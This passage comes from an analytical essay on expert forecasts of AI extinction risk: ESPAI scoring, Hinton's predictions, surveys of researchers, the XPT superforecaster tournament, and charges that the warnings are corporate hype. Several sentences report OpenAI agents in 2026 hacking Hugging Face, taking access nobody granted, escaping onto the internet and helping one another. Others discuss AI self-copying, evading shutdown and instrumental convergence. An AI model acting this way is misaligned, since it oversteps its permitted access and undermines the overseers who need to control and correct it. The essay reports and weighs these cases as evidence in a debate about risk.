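Earlier rounds of the survey give a longer record. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, scored the 2016 forecasts and found them remarkably good, with six milestones coming earlier than the researchers expected and six later. AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* reached a similar verdict. Nine milestones were expected and ten were met, and the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers would have scored worse if they had expected everything to happen 1.5 times sooner or later.

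The 2022 forecasts were bad. By the time Alexander scored them, nine milestones had been reached, all before their predicted dates. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving that early. Respondents expected AI to become good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, but Alexander's judges agreed that a program had reached that standard in 2019. About three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT met five milestones that researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

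Alexander suggests that the profession's forecasting only appeared to get much worse in the six years between the surveys. Many respondents may have chosen a delay that sounded reasonable for a task of that difficulty, say five years for something moderately hard, and they would have given much the same delay in either year. In 2016 those delays happened to produce the right dates. He found that the typical predicted date became three years later between the surveys, which is halfway between the zero years expected if researchers had been predicting fixed dates and the six expected if they had been repeating fixed delays.

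Researchers have sometimes overestimated AI progress too. In 2016, they expected AI to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as people by about 2021, but it had done neither when Alexander wrote. People who expect rapid progress can also overestimate it. The *AI 2027* scenario, which forecasts very fast progress, predicted that the best system would score 85% on a test of fixing real software faults by mid-2025. The actual score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

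Researchers' forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In 2016 they did not expect AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for university students, until 2051. According to *hurtling through 2026*, several AI systems had achieved perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by July 2026. Researchers' knowledge of how current systems work did not let them reliably predict what those systems would soon be able to do.

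### What the errors imply about danger

Researchers expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, and their forecast about mathematics was wrong by 24 years. These errors do not show that researchers also underestimate the danger, or that their judgment about extinction risk should not be trusted.

The pace of AI progress affects only the first factor in the multiplication above, the chance that a capable enough system exists. When a question has no deadline, many researchers presumably put that chance fairly close to 1 already. The ESPAI median was 5% whether or not AI Impacts added "within the next 100 years" to the question, so expecting advanced AI two decades sooner would change the answer very little.

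Faster progress could also raise or lower the chance of losing control of AI. It leaves less time to develop safeguards, which is the usual reason for alarm, but a system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis might also help researchers find better safeguards. The milestones can't show which effect is larger, because they measure what AI can do, not whether people can control it. The errors undermine the belief that there are decades left to prepare, which is a common reason for comfort.

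One ESPAI question was more directly about the danger. AI Impacts listed eleven traits and asked researchers how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each one in 2043. Only "take actions to attain power" had a median answer below 50%. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in 2026 gained access that nobody had given them. If that counts as attaining power, researchers underestimated the likelihood of a trait that matters directly to the warnings. It may not count, since an agent that seizes access to finish a task might have no further use for it. But the question was about "at least some" systems, so a few clear cases would be enough to show that the trait exists.

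### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, the best-known signatory of the CAIS statement, also made one of the best-known failed forecasts by an AI researcher. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals were still training and hiring them. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said that he had meant only the reading of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

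That defense is partly fair, because AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan. But Hinton's advice was about careers, and radiologists do more than analyze images. They also talk to other doctors, perform procedures and take legal responsibility for diagnoses. Hospitals and regulators also adopt new tools slowly. Hinton knew the technology as well as anyone, but he was wrong about how a profession would respond to it. A forecast of extinction depends even more on how people respond.

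Jensen Huang claimed in September 2026 that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong, and radiology is the obvious example to support him. But the claim is false, because Hinton argued for decades that neural networks would work when most of his field had given up on them, and modern AI is the result. He has also made the mistake of expecting progress too late, since until 2023 he thought that AI smarter than people was decades away. His record shows excellent judgment about what neural networks can learn and poor judgment about dates.

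Hinton replied in October that he wasn't predicting anything specific. Constantin quotes him as adding, "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance." This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it doesn't support his estimate of 10% to 20%. That estimate is a forecast, and Hinton's record on timing and social change is a reason to treat it as rough. Huang dismissed Hinton's predictions in a September interview, but he also said in it that AI laboratories should not release systems they can't control, so the two men disagree much more about the probability than about whether control matters.

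### Familiarity with AI safety

Even if publishing on machine learning doesn't make someone an expert on controlling AI, reading about control might. Field studied whether AI experts know the main ideas of AI safety research and whether those who do are more worried.

Most of the 1,090 people he emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and researchers from the Cambridge AI safety fellowship that funded the survey. Of the 111 people who responded, about two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship.

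Field asked how well respondents knew various concepts. One was instrumental convergence, the technical name for the standard reply to LeCun, that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off. Yet 63% of the respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. Just 21% knew it well or fairly well. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, which doesn't match his own results.)

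The respondents least familiar with AI safety concepts were also the least concerned. Only 15% of those who knew about scalable oversight, which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs", compared with 41% of the others. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated.

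That relationship is weak, accounting for about 5% of the variation in people's answers, and with 111 respondents the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to −0.40. The safety researchers may also have produced much of it. There were at most ten of them, but their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics. People who work on AI safety know its vocabulary and tend to be worried, so a few of them could create a modest correlation even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else. Recalculating the correlation without them would be an easy way to check this.

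Grace and colleagues report a large gap in ESPAI between respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines and those who had thought little, but the figures don't fit the rest of their results. They report that 71% of the first group gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of the second. That would mean about 1,000 such answers from the two groups together, which is nearly all of the answers of 10% or more in the entire survey, leaving almost none for the 900 or so people in between. The medians of 9% and 5% on the direct extinction questions are a safer guide, and they show a much smaller gap.

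Field favors the explanation that knowledge produces concern. On this view, many skeptics reject a version of the argument they picked up from films, and would worry more if they knew the real one. He points out that 77% of his respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which means few of them dismissed the subject entirely.

The other explanation for the correlation is that concern leads people to learn about the subject. People who find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it and learn the vocabulary than people who quickly dismiss it as silly. The correlation would then exist even if the literature had never changed anyone's mind. Field acknowledges the related problem that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer his survey.

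In a small experiment within his own survey, he randomly assigned respondents one of four short readings. Three were warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell on AI alignment, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is weak evidence against the view that knowledge produces concern, because only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, and five minutes of reading doesn't make someone knowledgeable.

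A better study would recruit machine-learning researchers who have no particular view on AI risk and pay them to take a course of perhaps 20 hours. Half would be randomly assigned to study AI safety, and the rest would spend the same time on an unrelated subject. The investigators would test what participants had learned instead of asking how familiar they felt with the subject, and would measure their concern before the course, after it and a year later. With about 175 people in each group, the study would have a good chance of detecting a shift of 0.3 standard deviations, which is fairly small. A cheaper alternative would be to survey the same doctoral students every year and see whether their reading or their worry increased first.

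The course would have to include the best objections as well as the case for concern. Otherwise the study might only show that one-sided arguments tend to persuade people, which is true even of bad arguments. No such study exists, and the people who know most about controlling advanced AI are largely people who chose the subject because it already worried them.

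## Tested forecasters and the ranking beside nuclear war and pandemics

One way around that problem is to ask people who are good at forecasting and have no special attachment to AI. Superforecasters have a measured record of unusual accuracy on short-range questions, such as who will win a foreign election. They can also estimate the chances of nuclear war and pandemics. The CAIS statement put AI alongside those two dangers, but its signatories didn't have to compare the three, so superforecasters' estimates allow a better test of the statement than counting its signatures.

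The Forecasting Research Institute, which the economist Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock help run, tried this in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### How the tournament worked

The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, who had earned the title in earlier research or in contests that the company Good Judgment ran. The other 80 were experts: 32 specialists in AI, 12 in nuclear weapons, 12 in biological risks, 9 in climate change and 15 generalists who study long-run risks to humanity.

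The institute recruited many of its experts through organizations that work on existential risk, so they were not a cross-section of their fields. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Machine-learning researchers who don't take the subject seriously are even less likely to spend five months debating it than to fill in AI Impacts' 16-minute survey.

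Participants estimated the chance that each danger would cause a catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and the chance that it would cause extinction, meaning fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The extinction question is narrower than AI Impacts' question, because an AI system that permanently ruled over surviving humans would not count.

Karger described the four stages in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. Next, the institute merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage, and they wrote more than 5 million words explaining them.

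Paying people for accuracy is difficult when the outcome may not be known until 2100. For dates after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters will say. The institute hoped that whoever understood the arguments best would also be best at predicting what other careful people would conclude.

People who scored well on this measure were less worried. The top fifth of AI experts, which was only five people, gave a median of 0.24% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 3% for all AI experts. Reciprocal scoring also can't detect an error that everyone shares. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, points out that superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were good at predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

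The institute kept the worst pandemics out of the debate because its funders feared that written arguments about them might help someone build a weapon. Participants estimated those risks in surveys before and after the tournament but did not discuss them. Only seven biorisk experts completed the second survey, so their medians could easily have been different.

### The three dangers side by side

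The table gives median estimates for the period up to 2100. Each expert figure comes from specialists in that danger, except the one in the last row, which comes from all the experts.

| Cause | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 4% | 8% |
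| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 0.8% | 3% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.85% |
| Any cause | 1% | 6% | 9% | 20% |

The pathogen figures come from Bridget Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, and the nuclear experts' 8% comes from a blog post, *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023).

Superforecasters ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction, at about five times the risk from nuclear war and 30 times the risk from pandemics. But they thought nuclear war was nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and they put the risk of such a catastrophe from AI only slightly above the risk from natural and engineered pandemics combined.

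The order changes because superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe was much more likely than the others to end in extinction. Their median for extinction is about 18% of their median for catastrophe when the cause is AI, about 2% for nuclear war and 0.2% for a natural pandemic. Dividing medians gives only a rough comparison, but the differences are very large. Wars and diseases tend to leave survivors in remote places, whereas an AI system might keep working against people until none were left. Some participants doubted that it would, because it would have little reason to hunt down villagers who posed no threat to it.

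The ranking also depends on the date. Superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, a tenth of their figure for nuclear war, but their figure for AI by 2050 was three times the nuclear one. The CAIS statement gives no date, so two people could agree with it and still rank the dangers differently for the next decade.

The expert columns are harder to interpret because different people estimated each risk. AI specialists gave AI higher figures than nuclear specialists gave nuclear war, but people who choose to study a danger may fear it most. The 15 generalists' estimates are more useful here, since they didn't specialize in any of the three dangers. Their median for extinction from AI was 4.75%, the highest median any group gave for any single cause. But they had chosen to study threats to humanity, so they were hardly neutral about whether such threats are serious.

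Williams writes that every group considered biological risks the least likely of the three to cause extinction. That is true of the superforecasters, but the specialists' median was higher for engineered pathogens (1%) than for nuclear war (0.55%). The pathogen median comes from seven people, so neither ranking is well supported.

AI specialists put the probability of extinction from AI at about eight times the superforecasters' estimate, and nuclear specialists put the probability of extinction from nuclear war at about seven times the superforecasters'. Since the gap is nearly as large for nuclear weapons, which have already killed people, AI's lack of a history can't fully explain why AI specialists were more alarmed than superforecasters. But experts and superforecasters agreed closely about asteroids and other natural causes outside human control, for which there are better data.

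Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and pandemics, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Some people may just think the world is fragile, which would raise all their estimates but leave the order much the same. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the percentages. Any inflation from answering in percentages instead of odds would also affect the ranking less, though superforecasters were at least willing to give very small numbers, such as one in a million for 2030.

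The institute also asked people how they would spend money and time on reducing these risks, a question closer to what the CAIS statement asserted. Both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of the time of 100 new researchers. AI lost its lead only when participants had $50 billion to divide in an imagined world with no existing efforts. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave nuclear war the most of that money and AI the second most. They apparently thought nuclear war deserved more money in total but AI was more neglected. So people who put extinction from AI at well under 1% still made it a priority, though anyone who joins a tournament about existential risk probably takes the subject seriously.

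### Why argument changed so few minds

Months of debate barely narrowed the gap between experts and superforecasters, even though participants were offered money for persuading others. Fatigue may explain some of this, since many people had been taking part for months by the time the two groups met. One participant wrote in a comment on the institute's announcement that a single pandemic forecast had taken about 90 minutes, that replies often took more than a week, and that teammates were mostly anonymous usernames.

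The institute tested that explanation in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 22 participants, some very concerned about AI and others skeptical, each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

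Karger concluded that the two sides understood each other's arguments, so their disagreement did not come from a lack of engagement. He had hoped to trace it to differing predictions about events that would soon show who was right. But the answer to the best question the group found about events before 2030 would be expected to narrow the 25-percentage-point gap by only about one point.

One question from that search was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off. Skeptics gave this about a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. The OpenAI agents that got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face in 2026 did not meet that whole description, but they came much closer to it than one would expect from a 1% forecast.

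The evidence favored two other explanations: the groups had different expectations about the distant future, and they had different views of how the world works, such as how well governments respond to danger. Both groups expected powerful AI. Skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically important fields by 2100.

The two groups' forecasts for the next 1,000 years were also surprisingly close. Skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a broader set of bad outcomes from AI, which included extinction but also the loss of half the population together with a large fall in human wellbeing. If a 30% risk were spread evenly over 1,000 years, the chance of a bad outcome before 2100 would be about 2.3%. The skeptics' estimate for this century was far lower, so they must have expected most of the danger to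 come later or to fall short of extinction.

Karger takes this to mean that much of the disagreement is about timing. If so, it is misleading to cite the superforecasters' 0.38% as a verdict that AI is safe. Someone can think catastrophe very unlikely this century because they expect capable systems to arrive slowly, giving people time to adapt. That person would have reason to worry more if the systems came sooner.

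### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers, on subjects including nuclear weapons, bioweapons, energy and AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

However, the experts forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters, although both groups underestimated its speed. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, compared with 24.6% for the experts, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk.

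This weakens a common argument for the lower estimates. In the blog post that supplied the 8% figure for nuclear experts, the case for preferring superforecasters is that they have a better track record than specialists. In this tournament their record was no better, and on AI it was worse. Part of the experts' lead may be luck or timing, since two years can be enough to disprove a forecast that AI will advance slowly, but not a forecast that it will transform the economy by 2050.

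When asked to assume faster AI progress, superforecasters raised their estimate of extinction risk more than fourfold, but it was still a sixth of the AI experts' estimate under the same assumption. In the survey after the tournament, the institute asked both groups to assume that by 2070 there would be AGI, which it defined as cheap AI able to replace human labor completely or to transform the economy as much. The superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median among the AI experts who answered rose from 2% to 6%.

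The superforecasters' answers on this point don't fit together well. Their median date for an advanced AI system was 2060, which implies at least a 50% chance of one by 2070. They put the risk at 1% if AGI arrives by then, so their total should be at least 0.5%, more than twice the 0.225% they gave. The two questions defined advanced AI differently, and medians need not add up, but the mismatch suggests that the superforecasters' figure, like the AI researchers' 5%, did not come from a careful model.

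### Why short-range skill may not carry over

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that calibration carries over to rare events. Their doubt applies to superforecasters too, because superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers became known within about two years. Karger says that most forecasting research uses questions where the true probability is between 20% and 80%, and that nobody yet knows how best to get estimates for very unlikely events.

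The usual scoring method shows why skill on the first kind of question reveals so little about the second. Researchers identified superforecasters largely by their Brier scores. If the true probability of an event is q and someone forecasts p, the expected penalty for the error is

(p − q)²

A forecaster who says 60% when the truth is 50% loses 0.01. One who says 3% when the truth is 0.38% loses about 0.0007, a fifteenth as much, even though the second forecast is nearly eight times too high. Someone could become a superforecaster while regularly misjudging rare events by that factor in either direction, and the superforecasters and the AI experts differ by the same factor.

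Superforecasters still have habits that ought to help, such as looking for comparable cases and changing their minds in small steps. They may also be better than AI researchers at judging how governments would respond to an emergency, which is a large part of the question. These are reasons to include their forecasts, but not to assume they are right whenever they disagree with specialists.

### Estimates from 2026

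In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a more regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which it will question AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public over three years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the ninth round, held in May and June 2026. In that round, the institute asked about a catastrophe of the same size as in the XPT, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

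| AI-related catastrophe by | Experts' median if AI progress is slow | Experts' median if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. By December 2026, AI had gone well beyond an assistant's role in mathematics, though not in physical work, so the right-hand column is probably more relevant.

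The panel also estimated the risk of a catastrophe from any cause. In these experts' opinion, AI's place in the ranking depends heavily on how fast it improves. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow, with the rest coming from nuclear war, pandemics and everything else.

Those shares are less clear-cut than they look because AI risk overlaps with the risks it is ranked alongside. Some panelists gave AI a large share because they expected it to play a part in almost any disaster. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus that killed a billion people, that would be both an AI catastrophe and a pandemic. Similarly, a nuclear war that began with a faulty AI warning system would also be an AI catastrophe.

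The institute's published summary omits superforecasters' medians for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, but gives them for a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters thought this 70% likely, experts 62% and the public 35%. Superforecasters therefore considered serious harm from AI slightly more likely than experts did. Their skepticism in the XPT seems to have been about whether harm would grow to the scale of extinction. Some LEAP panelists likewise expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act before a tenth of humanity died.

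### Rankings and demonstrated harm

AI is still not a demonstrated danger in the way that nuclear weapons and pandemics are. Superforecasters ranked nuclear war as the most likely cause of a catastrophe that would kill a tenth of humanity, which is consistent with giving more weight to demonstrated harm.

But a history of harm is a less reliable guide to future risk than the objection implies. The XPT teams could draw on centuries of epidemics to estimate the chance that a natural pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. Several teams calculated that the historical rate implied a chance of about 20% to 24%. The superforecasters' final median was 3.63% and the biorisk experts' was 8.14%, largely because they thought modern medicine had made the historical rate a poor guide. Even for the best-documented danger on the list, the forecasters' judgment about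 what had changed lowered the estimate by a factor of about three to six.

No war or disease has ever come close to leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive, so forecasters have to estimate the risk of extinction by extrapolating from smaller disasters. Their nuclear and pandemic estimates are better informed than their AI estimates, because they know much more about how wars and epidemics start, spread and end than about how an AI system might try to take control, but extinction from nuclear war or a pandemic is still not a demonstrated danger.

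Ignorance about AI could also have pushed it up the ranking. A forecaster who understands how epidemics burn out can give extinction from a natural virus a tiny probability. Someone who has no idea how a conflict with a superhuman AI system would end can't rule out extinction as confidently, and will give it a higher probability. Some of AI's fivefold lead over nuclear war may reflect that ignorance. This would be a reason to study the danger before relying on the estimate, and it is consistent with how the superforecasters divided the extra $10,000.

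The ranking counters the suspicion that only AI insiders would place AI beside nuclear war and pandemics. Most of the superforecasters had no professional stake in AI, underestimated how fast it would advance, and thought it very unlikely to kill everyone. They still judged it more likely to cause extinction than nuclear war or pandemics, both of which have already killed people.

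## The charge that the warnings are hype or serve commercial interests

Unlike most of the superforecasters, the company heads Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis have a commercial stake in AI, and many people suspect that their talk of extinction is good for business. Critics who use the word "hype" may mean that the warnings advertise the product's power, invite rules that would shut out smaller rivals and open models (which anyone can download and modify), draw attention away from harm AI is already doing, or postpone legal responsibility to a vague future. These charges imply different behavior from the companies, so evidence against one may support another.

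### What a motive does to a warning

An expert who profits from warning about AI extinction risk may still be right, but the same warning would be stronger evidence if it came from an expert who stood to lose by it. Someone who gains from a warning is more likely to give it even if it is false.

Suppose a company head with nothing to gain or lose would warn of extinction with probability 0.5 if the danger were serious and 0.1 if it were negligible. A commercial reason to warn might raise those probabilities to 0.8 and 0.5, while a commercial reason to keep quiet might lower them to 0.3 and 0.03.

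| Effect of the warning on the speaker's business | Probability of warning if the danger is serious | Probability of warning if it is negligible | Likelihood ratio | Reader's probability afterwards, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | about 36% |
| Helps it | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | about 15% |
| Hurts it | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | about 53% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. Even the self-interested warning raises the reader's estimate a little. A stronger motive could lower the ratio to 1. The warning would then be uninformative, but it still wouldn't be evidence that AI is safe.

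The discount applies only to people who have the motive, so it leaves untouched the hundred or so professors on the CAIS list.

### Danger as an advertisement

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) summarizes and rejects the charge that the warnings serve as advertising by implying that an AI smart enough to kill everyone must be smart enough to do your office work. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a fuller case in their 2025 book *The AI Con*, arguing that people who promise AI will save us and people who fear it will doom us both exaggerate what the technology can do.

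OpenAI's early history gives the charge some support. In February 2019 the company announced that its language model GPT-2 was too risky to release in full, because people might use it to mass-produce fake news. The decision got a lot of press coverage. OpenAI released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

That warning was about misuse, though, which is easier to turn into a boast than loss of control. A company that says criminals would love its product is praising it, whereas admitting that it may be unable to control the product reveals a defect that would worry a bank choosing software for its customers' accounts.

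If warnings of extinction helped sell AI, we would also expect the people with the most AI to sell to give them most often. In late 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely checked what the leaders of the largest technology companies had said about the risk (*Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, 2024). Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms at the time, and their leaders had mostly played the risk down or avoided the subject. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, thought the idea of an AI overlord was overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia had grown eightfold in two years, compared AI to a microwave oven. Elon Musk was the only current leader of a very large technology firm who explicitly called AI an existential risk.

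Some of the quotations are less clear-cut than they seem. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, but a reader commenting on Lovely's article pointed out that in February he had said runaway AI, if it happened, would be "a real problem".

The finding is good evidence against a plot by the technology industry as a whole, but weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon have other businesses to protect, whereas a young company that sells only AI has more reason to persuade investors that AI will change everything. The heads of the three leading AI developers had all said that AI could cause extinction. We would expect this pattern if the warnings were advertising, but also if people who were already worried about AI had founded those companies.

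The timing favors the second explanation. As Alexander points out, several company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The warning was of some use to him, since OpenAI recruited its first researchers partly by promising to develop AI safely. But if he had been using fear to raise money, we would expect him to have warned more as he needed more money. By November 2023, when OpenAI was raising far more money, he was saying that he didn't think we would all go extinct, and his September 2024 essay on the future of AI did not mention extinction. Amodei published a long essay on AI's benefits the next month, partly to shake off a reputation as a "doomer".

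Lovely thinks the founders were sincere and grew quieter under pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, but he allows that they may have changed their minds. Either way, the charge that the warnings were advertising fits the record from 2015 to 2024 poorly.

### Rules that shut out rivals

Andrew Ng has made the best-known case that the warnings serve regulatory capture. In October 2023 he told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source software, and were creating fear of extinction to get laws that would damage it. Later that year he repeated the charge in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, which argued that licensing and burdensome reporting rules would "pull up the ladder" behind the companies already at the top.

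The mechanism is plausible. OpenAI could easily absorb the cost of a $20 million-a-year compliance department, but the same expense would put a company with ten employees out of business. Open models are especially vulnerable to regulation because developers can't supervise what people do with a model once it is on the internet.

Altman gave Ng good reason to be suspicious. Two weeks before the CAIS statement, he told a Senate committee that the United States should create an agency to license the most capable AI systems. He said the rules should not burden small companies or open-source projects below that level, but his own company would have been among the first to qualify for a license.

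OpenAI's lobbying in Europe is evidence against the charge that the warnings are aimed at regulatory capture, because leading companies seeking capture should have welcomed strict rules that they could afford and their rivals could not. Time magazine reported in June 2023, using documents obtained from the European Commission, that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act. In a 2022 paper for European officials, the company argued that its general-purpose model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, a label that would have brought heavy legal duties. Some of the amendments it proposed appeared in the version the European Parliament approved. In May 2023, between his Senate testimony and the CAIS statement, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the law, though he took this back within days.

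Another test was California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. It would have required developers to write and follow safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. The cost threshold exempted almost every startup, so the bill would have done little to hurt small rivals. It would have suited an established company that wanted to look responsible while holding back ambitious challengers, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it.

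Anthropic asked for amendments to the bill that would reduce the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. It got many of them, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without quite endorsing it. Musk supported the bill, but Newsom vetoed it.

Two of the companies whose leaders had signed the CAIS statement, OpenAI and Google, opposed the first serious American attempt to make safety rules binding. This is hard to explain as regulatory capture and fits better with the ordinary corporate wish to avoid regulation, as Lovely also argues. A defender of Ng could say that the companies wanted rules they would help write in Washington, not a state law written by someone else. That may be true of OpenAI, but an argument that can explain both support for regulation and opposition to it doesn't predict much.

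Ng accused nonprofits and individuals as well as companies. He accepted that some of the people who warn are sincere, but said that nonprofits can raise money to fight "phantoms" they have conjured up themselves, and that individuals gain visibility and speaking fees. These incentives are real, and they apply to people whom the charge of regulatory capture leaves out.

He also had a separate reason to look for hidden motives, which was that he could see no plausible way for AI to kill everyone. To illustrate, he multiplied rough estimates for three steps over the next 100 years. He put the chance that a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity at under 0.1%, the chance that other AI systems fail to notice and stop it at under 1%, and the chance that it then gains the means to kill everyone at under 1%:

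0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10 million

Ng called the calculation hypothetical and his assumptions debatable. His second number, the chance that other AI systems would fail to stop a rogue one, looks the least reliable today. He expected those systems to act as guards, but the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 helped one another. Those agents all belonged to one company and were not trying to kill anyone. Still, if the chance of other systems failing were 50% and the chance of a rogue system gaining the means were 10%, the result would be 1 in 20,000, or 500 times higher than Ng's, with his first number unchanged.

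The calculation's strength is that it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. If Ng is right about the three steps, the danger is negligible no matter how honest the signatories were. Showing that Altman wanted a license would not reduce the danger if Ng is wrong.

### Attention taken from present harm

In April 2026 AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit based in Berlin and Zurich that investigates automated decision-making, published a newer version of the distraction charge, *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026). Kayser-Bril contrasts AI executives with the American cigarette executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives have found a better method, flooding the debate with possible future dangers. In early 2023 European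 politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, and the AI Act threatened company profits. In his account, talk of extinction made those problems look small and suggested that only the companies could control what they had made.

Kayser-Bril supports this by pointing to a change in official language. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the wording of the CAIS statement in a speech, and moments later praised the voluntary rules companies had accepted in the United States. He says she later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

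The speech shows that the warning reached the top of European politics, but the rest of the story is less convincing. He is wrong that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published the statement; they signed it, and a nonprofit published it. The final AI Act, adopted in 2024, kept its rules on matters such as discriminatory hiring software and required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess large-scale risks, among other new duties. Concern about future dangers therefore gave the companies more rules to follow. The Commission's main proposal to loosen the Act came in November 2025, more than two years after the speech, and its stated purpose was to make European business more competitive.

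The comparison with tobacco also helps those who reject the charge. Kayser-Bril calls the strategy radically new and notes that even the nuclear power industry always minimized the danger of its reactors. If no earlier industry found it profitable to announce that its product might kill everyone, there is reason to doubt that AI companies have. Kayser-Bril does not claim to know of any plan, and thinks it more likely that executives noticed the story worked and kept telling it.

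If extinction warnings distract people from AI's present harms, as critics charge, people who hear the warnings should worry less about those harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three experiments with about 10,800 people, published in 2025. Participants who read about AI as an existential threat became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation.

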